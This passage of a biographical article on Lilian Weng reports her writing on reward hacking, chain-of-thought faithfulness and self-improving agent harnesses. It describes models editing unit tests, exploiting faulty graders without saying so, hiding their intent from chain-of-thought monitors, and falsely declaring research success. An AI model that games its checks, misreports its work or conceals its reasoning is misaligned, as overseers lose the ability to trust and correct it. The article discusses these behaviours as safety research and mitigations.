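Later work supports her concern about definitions. In *HalluLens* (2025), Bang, Ji and colleagues found that inconsistent definitions had left researchers without a common framework for measuring hallucination, and they built a benchmark with separate tests for extrinsic hallucinations. Lecture notes from MIT explain that a model can hallucinate even if its training data contains no errors. For example, a model that has not learned a person's birthday has no pattern to work it out from, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong.

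### Reward hacking

Weng published *Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* on November 28, 2024, 13 days after leaving OpenAI. She defined reward hacking as a model trained with RL exploiting flaws or ambiguities in the reward function to get a high reward without learning or completing the intended task. In one of her examples, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to move between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to grasp it.

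A coding model rewarded for passing unit tests, which are small programs that check whether code works, can learn to change the tests instead of fixing the code. Weng called this "pretty concerning". She thought such behavior, along with answers that flatter users by repeating their opinions, was probably one of the main obstacles to deploying more autonomous AI.

RLHF is vulnerable because human ratings are an imperfect measure of a good answer, and the reward model predicts those ratings imperfectly. Weng cited a study by Wen and colleagues in which RLHF made people more likely to approve a model's answers but did not necessarily make the answers more correct. Evaluators also made more mistakes when judging the model after RLHF, partly because it had become better at defending wrong answers.

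She warned that using language models as graders creates further openings for exploitation, since they may favor their own output or whichever answer they see first. The same risk applies to her team's rule-based rewards, although narrow yes-or-no questions leave less room for such biases than an overall score would.

Weng wrote that most research on reward hacking had defined the problem or shown that it exists, and she called for more work on practical ways to reduce it, especially in RLHF. The solutions she reviewed were limited. For example, researchers had tried to detect reward hacking by comparing a model's actions with a trusted model's, but no detector scored above 60% in every environment, on a scale where guessing scores 50%. She hoped to write a separate post on mitigations soon.

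Reward hacking has since appeared in leading models. The research organization METR found in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 reward hacked in 1% to 2% of task attempts, according to EA Crux Project's *Reward Hacking*. Researchers have taken up the kind of work Weng asked for. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, presented at a 2026 conference, compares several remedies in a setting where a small coding model can overwrite its own tests. Another 2026 paper, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, surveys ways to detect and reduce the problem and warns that learned shortcuts can develop into deception.

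### Leaving OpenAI

Weng announced on November 8, 2024, that she was leaving OpenAI, and her last day was November 15. She said that after seven years there, she felt ready to reset and explore something new. She expressed confidence in her team and did not say where she was going. OpenAI praised her contributions to "breakthrough safety research and building rigorous technical safeguards" in a statement to TechCrunch that AI News quoted.

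Many people who worked on safety left OpenAI that year, and several openly criticized the company. Leike resigned in May, shortly after Sutskever, and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Techyes, *OpenAI researcher resigns, claiming safety has taken ‘a backseat to shiny products’*). OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team that month. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had quit in April, told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of roughly 30 people working on AGI safety remained.

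Miles Brundage, who led the company's preparations for AGI, left in October. Fortune (2024) reported that he objected to growing restrictions on what he could publish and thought warnings about AI would be more credible from outside the industry. Richard Ngo, who had worked for Brundage, resigned the week after Weng's announcement. In a message quoted by Transformer's *Yet another AI safety researcher has left OpenAI*, Ngo said unanswered questions about the previous year had made it harder to trust that working there would benefit the world.

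Weng made no such complaint when she left, but neither her silence nor the timing of her departure shows whether she agreed with her colleagues. Kokotajlo's figures concern AGI safety, while Weng's team, which had grown to more than 80 people, mainly worked on current products. OpenAI could therefore have been investing more in the safety of its products even as it lost people who worked on longer-term risks.

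### The team after Weng

Johannes Heidecke, one of Weng's co-authors on the rule-based rewards paper, succeeded her as head of Safety Systems in 2024. In *OpenAI’s Head of Safety Is Leaving the Company* (WIRED, July 10, 2026), Zeff reported that Heidecke was leaving as well. Saachi Jain, who had led other safety teams at OpenAI, became interim head.

Jain reports to Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* called Glaese's role newly created, but Weng held the same title in 2024. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff that moving safety into research would give safety teams an earlier and more direct influence on models and launches. Chen also wrote, in a passage reproduced by Fast Feed, that faster training and shorter release cycles had made safety work harder to coordinate. Critics say that a safety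 team inside the research organization is less independent and has less power to delay a product.

OpenAI continued the reorganization in August by dissolving the Preparedness team and giving its duties to other groups, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). Safety Systems was the only one of the three teams from 2023 that remained.

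## Thinking Machines Lab and the return to OpenAI, 2025 to 2026

After leaving OpenAI, Weng joined Thinking Machines Lab, a startup run by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. According to Contrary Research's *Thinking Machines Lab*, Murati had recruited five co-founders by January 2025, all former OpenAI employees: Weng, John Schulman, Barret Zoph, Andrew Tulloch and Luke Metz. Murati announced the company in February 2025, when it had about 30 researchers, 20 of them from OpenAI. She gave it three priorities: helping people adapt AI systems to their own needs, building strong foundations for more capable models, and encouraging open science.

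By July 2025, the company had raised $2 billion in a round led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Reports at the time put its value at $12 billion. Axios' *AI startup founders are in flux* (2026) gives a value of $8 billion before the investment, which would mean $10 billion after it.

### Tinker and Inkling

Thinking Machines released its first product, Tinker, in October 2025. Tinker is a service for fine-tuning open-weight models, whose learned parameters anyone can download. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples to improve it at a particular task. Customers submit training jobs, and Thinking Machines runs them on its own computers.

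Thinking Machines released its own open-weight model, Inkling, on July 15, 2026. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026), the model has 975 billion parameters but uses only 41 billion, about 4%, for each token (a word or piece of a word). This design, called a mixture of experts, reduces the computation needed to run a large model. The company trained Inkling on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video.

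The company acknowledged that Inkling was not the strongest model available but promoted it as a good one to customize. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that the last phase of Inkling's training used data generated by other open models, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

Weng's contribution to either product is unclear. News coverage and company profiles call her a co-founder but don't identify the projects she led. In a post on X, Weng said that being a co-founder had "forced" her to develop new perspectives on company strategy and team building, so at least some of her work was management. One feature of Inkling's training resembles her robotics research. The company varied the set of tools the model could use so that it would not depend on any particular set, much as domain randomization varied the physics of a simulation.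 The idea was common by 2026, so the resemblance is not evidence that she was involved.

Half of the co-founders left before Inkling came out. Tulloch went to Meta in October 2025, and Zoph and Metz returned to OpenAI in January 2026 during a wave of departures (Kahn and Goldman, 2026, *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*). The two companies presented Zoph's exit differently, and their statements don't establish who ended the relationship. Murati announced the exit first, describing it as a split. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's CEO of applications, then said that the moves had been planned for weeks, according to eWEEK's *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Lab Loses Key Leaders*.

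### Why We Think

During her first year at the company, Weng published one long post on Lil'Log, *Why We Think* (May 2025). Schulman gave her feedback on it and edited parts directly. Weng wanted to explain why models benefit from test-time compute, the computation a model does while answering a question rather than during training. Models often use it to write out a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer.

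One reason is that a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, does roughly two operations per active parameter for each token it produces, whether the question is easy or hard. For a model of Inkling's size, that is about 82 billion operations per token.

Weng's example of a question that people can't answer immediately is 12,345 × 56,789. A model that replies at once has only those 82 billion operations for each token of the answer. If it writes 200 tokens of working first, it does about 16 trillion more, and each step can use earlier results. The model can do more computation on harder problems by writing longer chains.

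Extra thinking does not fully make up for a weaker model, however. Weng cited Snell and colleagues, who found that extra thinking could close a small gap in ability on easy and medium questions but helped less on hard ones. She concluded that developers still need to train a capable model.

Weng warned that "we cannot by default assume" that a chain of thought faithfully shows how a model reached its answer. Training may never have rewarded the model for describing its reasoning accurately, and the human explanations it learned from may contain mistakes.

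Researchers can test this by adding a misleading hint to a question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favors a certain answer. If the hint changes the model's answer, a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint. Models trained to reason mentioned it more often than other models, but not reliably. In another experiment, by Chen and colleagues, models learned to exploit a faulty grader on more than 99% of prompts. In over half of the test settings, they mentioned the exploit less than 2% of the time.

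Reading a model's chain of thought can still catch it cheating. Baker and colleagues tried rewarding a model during training for reasoning that looked honest. The model cheated slightly less often but learned to produce reasoning that concealed its intent, which made the remaining cheating harder to detect. Weng advised developers to be very cautious about optimizing the chain of thought directly, or to avoid it altogether.

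### Where self-improvement might begin

On July 4, 2026, Weng published *Harness Engineering for Self-Improvement*, a survey of research on recursive self-improvement (RSI). The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine smarter than any person could design even better machines, and predicted that an "intelligence explosion" would follow (quoted in Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*). Weng traced the term RSI to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who used it in 2008 for an AI that uses its intelligence to improve the machinery behind that intelligence.

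In modern systems, that could mean a model rewriting its own weights, the learned numbers that determine what it does. Weng also counted a model that improves either the process for training its successor or the software that puts models to use. She focused on the harness, the software around a model that manages its workflow, memory, tools and sub-agents. Coding products such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex have a harness. She compared the harness to an operating system, which hides complexity behind a simple interface.

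Weng described three common design patterns for harnesses. A harness usually runs the model in a loop in which the model plans, acts, tests the result and tries again until it reaches the goal, sometimes asking the user for clarification. The harness also keeps logs, code changes and other records in files, because a long job produces more text than the model can take in at once. Finally, it can start sub-agents that work in parallel, for instance on different explanations for a bug. The main agent checks on them, stops the ones that fail and combines the results. Weng recommended saving the sub-agents' output in files too, so the main agent can recover after an interruption.

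Weng expected recursive self-improvement to start with developers automating the improvement of harnesses, and thought it unlikely to start with models directly rewriting their weights. Better harnesses would then let models do more of the research needed to improve models, and smarter models would need simpler harnesses. Models might eventually take over many of the harness's functions, but they would still need a way to access outside tools and information.

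Latent Space, an AI newsletter, reported that many readers thought the post moved the focus of RSI from weights to the harness. Weng was more tentative, saying it was hard to forecast how much RSI would depend on harnesses and that she expected full self-improvement to include changes to weights.

### A harness that edits itself

One of the systems she reviewed, Self-Harness, shows what this could look like in practice. Its developers, Zhang and colleagues, left the model's weights alone and had the model improve its own harness in a three-step loop:

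1. **Find weaknesses.** The system attempts a set of tasks with the current harness and groups its failures by cause. The error message alone is not enough, because two attempts can both run out of time for different reasons.
2. **Propose changes.** The same model, working inside the current harness, suggests several narrow edits. It sees which parts of the harness it may change, what went wrong, what worked and should be kept, and which edits it has already tried.
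3. **Test them.** The system tries each edit on the original tasks and on a separate, held-out set. It keeps an edit only if performance does not fall on either. It then starts again with the updated harness.

Suppose an agent often runs out of time because it waits for a command that never finishes. The model might propose running such commands in the background. If the old harness solved 20 of the 50 original tasks and 20 of the 50 held-out tasks, the edit is kept if the new harness solves 25 and 20, but rejected if it solves 30 and 18, because the edit may have fixed the original tasks in a way that causes problems elsewhere.

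The researchers tested the system with three models on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that agents carry out through a command line.

| Model | Held-out tasks solved before | Held-out tasks solved after |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 40.5% | 61.9% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 23.8% | 38.1% |
| GLM-5 | 42.9% | 57.1% |

These gains are large, but the initial harness was minimal, which left a lot of room for improvement. The held-out tasks were also used in deciding which edits to keep, so the results may be somewhat optimistic. All six percentages are consistent with just 42 attempts each, in which case the gains amount to six to nine more successes.

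The results also don't show that the improved harness was better at finding the next improvement, as it would have to be for the process to be recursive in the stronger sense. A Chinese survey of the field, 虎嗅网's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), found no public evidence that any improved system had become better at making further improvements. The survey covered AIDE², a system from the startup Weco that ran unattended for eight days and produced seven successive improvements to an agent. The improved agent also did better on tasks it had not seen, but Weco did not show that it was better at improving other agents.

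Improvement also depends on the model. Weng described an earlier system, STOP, in which a language model repeatedly rewrote the program it used to improve other programs. Performance rose with GPT-4 but fell with the weaker GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. She took this to mean that a harness can help a model make better use of its intelligence but can't replace that intelligence. In 2025 she had said much the same about extra thinking time.

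Self-Harness also worried her because letting a program edit its own harness is like letting it edit the operating system it runs on, which can break the boundaries that keep the system secure. She wanted developers to decide carefully what the program may change, and to exclude permissions and security controls.

### The challenges she listed

Weng ended the post with seven challenges. The most basic is evaluation. Self-improvement loops work best when software can check the result, for instance by measuring whether code runs faster. It is much harder to judge whether a research question is worth asking, or whether a surprising result deserves another experiment.

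A poor evaluator can also lead to reward hacking, the subject of Weng's 2024 post. She therefore thought the evaluator should be outside the loop, with held-out tests, checks on what the agent did, and human review of important decisions. Experience with AIDE² supports this advice. *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* (卡皮巴拉在硅谷, 2026), a Chinese account of several self-improvement projects, reported false speed-ups in that system and concluded that hidden tests and private scoring prevent cheating better than instructions not to cheat.

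Other challenges concern how a system searches for improvements. Researchers mostly publish their successes, so a model trained on their papers may not learn when to give up on an idea. Weng wanted harnesses to record failed attempts to help narrow the search. Systems that keep only the highest-scoring solutions can also end up with many versions of the same one, and may discard the best approach if it scores lower at first.

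Long projects also require an agent to keep track of more information, and Weng expected managing that information to become part of a model's core intelligence rather than a job for the harness. Success on these projects can take a long time to measure. A coding agent may finish its task but leave code that is hard for hundreds of other engineers to maintain, and the tests used in training rarely measure how easy code is to maintain.

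Weng illustrated these problems with a study by Trehan and Chopra, who gave AI agents simple tools and asked them to turn research ideas into papers. Human experts chose four ideas for the full process, and the agents completed only one. When the work got difficult, agents sometimes switched to an easier method than the one they had proposed. They also declared success when their results were noisy or the experiment had failed. Because the study covered only four attempts and models have improved since it came out in January 2026, it is more useful as a list of problems to check for than as a measure of what agents can do now.

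The last challenge on Weng's list was the role of people. She wrote that "humans should move up the stack, not be removed from the loop," meaning that people should supervise at the right moments and at a higher level instead of handling every step.

She also expected them to keep specifying goals, and compared this to prompting. Users once needed special tricks to get good answers from a language model. Better models made most of these tricks unnecessary, but users still had to explain their goals and constraints, give the relevant context, and say how to judge the result. When she announced the post on X, Weng repeated that this need would remain even if models took over much of what harnesses do.

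The comparison works better for goals than for evaluation. Eleven days after the post, Thinking Machines showed Inkling fine-tuning itself through Tinker. People chose the goal, a version of the model that never used the letter "e". Inkling planned the work, wrote the test and the training examples, ran the training, and loaded the new weights. Writing the test meant deciding how to measure success, which was easy here because a short program can find every "e" in a text. Letting a model write the test for a vaguer goal, such as good research, would be much riskier.

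The demonstration is also a small example of the path Weng had described, since Inkling used a harness, the coding tool OpenCode, to change its own weights. The process was not recursive, however, because avoiding a letter does not make a model better at training models.

### Returning to OpenAI

Weng announced her resignation from Thinking Machines in an X post dated Monday, July 27, 2026. She said that the stress and workload had gone beyond what her health could sustain and that she wanted a more predictable and limited role. OpenAI confirmed her return on Wednesday, July 29, according to The Next Web. The article's text misdates her resignation to Tuesday, but its headline correctly puts two days between the events.

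According to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026), Weng was the fourth co-founder to leave Thinking Machines within a year. That left Murati and Schulman from the original six. OpenAI confirmed that Weng would work on RSI, but neither Axios nor The Next Web gave her title or team.

OpenAI was already using AI heavily in its own research. At a July 2026 event, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, said that researchers would soon spend as much on Codex as the company spent on hiring researchers, according to The Information. OpenAI had also begun to score its models on tasks such as debugging research systems, improving training methods and running machine learning experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol, released that month, scored 57.9% on what the company calls its RSI (recursive self-improvement) Index, compared with 41.7% for GPT-5.5. The score is not a percentage of progress toward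 RSI, and because OpenAI has not published all the tasks or their weights, it is useful mainly for comparing the company's own models.

In September, OpenAI published *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, an account of how its research team uses coding agents. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, thought it showed that use of these agents grew sharply at the company in 2026, as it had almost everywhere else. OpenAI also announced that month that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern." It aims to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028.

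There is evidence of a similar acceleration at Anthropic. Salvaggio described an estimate by the evaluation organization METR that Anthropic's models had made about two years of progress in one year, measured by the earlier pace, and that AI assistance accounted for most of the speed-up. Salvaggio was skeptical, partly because Anthropic had commissioned the report and redacted the most useful evidence. He also questioned what the "self" in "recursive self-improvement" refers to. That question is fair for current systems, since people still choose their goals, budgets and tests, but AI can speed up research considerably without running the whole process.

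Some safety researchers worry that people may lose the ability to check what such a process produces. If a model helps build and judge its successor, any flaw in its judgment can carry over to the successor, which may then help judge the model after that. Versions of this problem are decades old. 虎嗅网 recounts how EURISKO, a 1981 program that revised its own rules, learned to credit itself with discoveries it had not made. People can spot this behavior in a small program, but it is much harder to find in a model that can hide its intentions, as the models in Baker's experiment did. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has said that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to responsibly keep scaling up at full speed for long.
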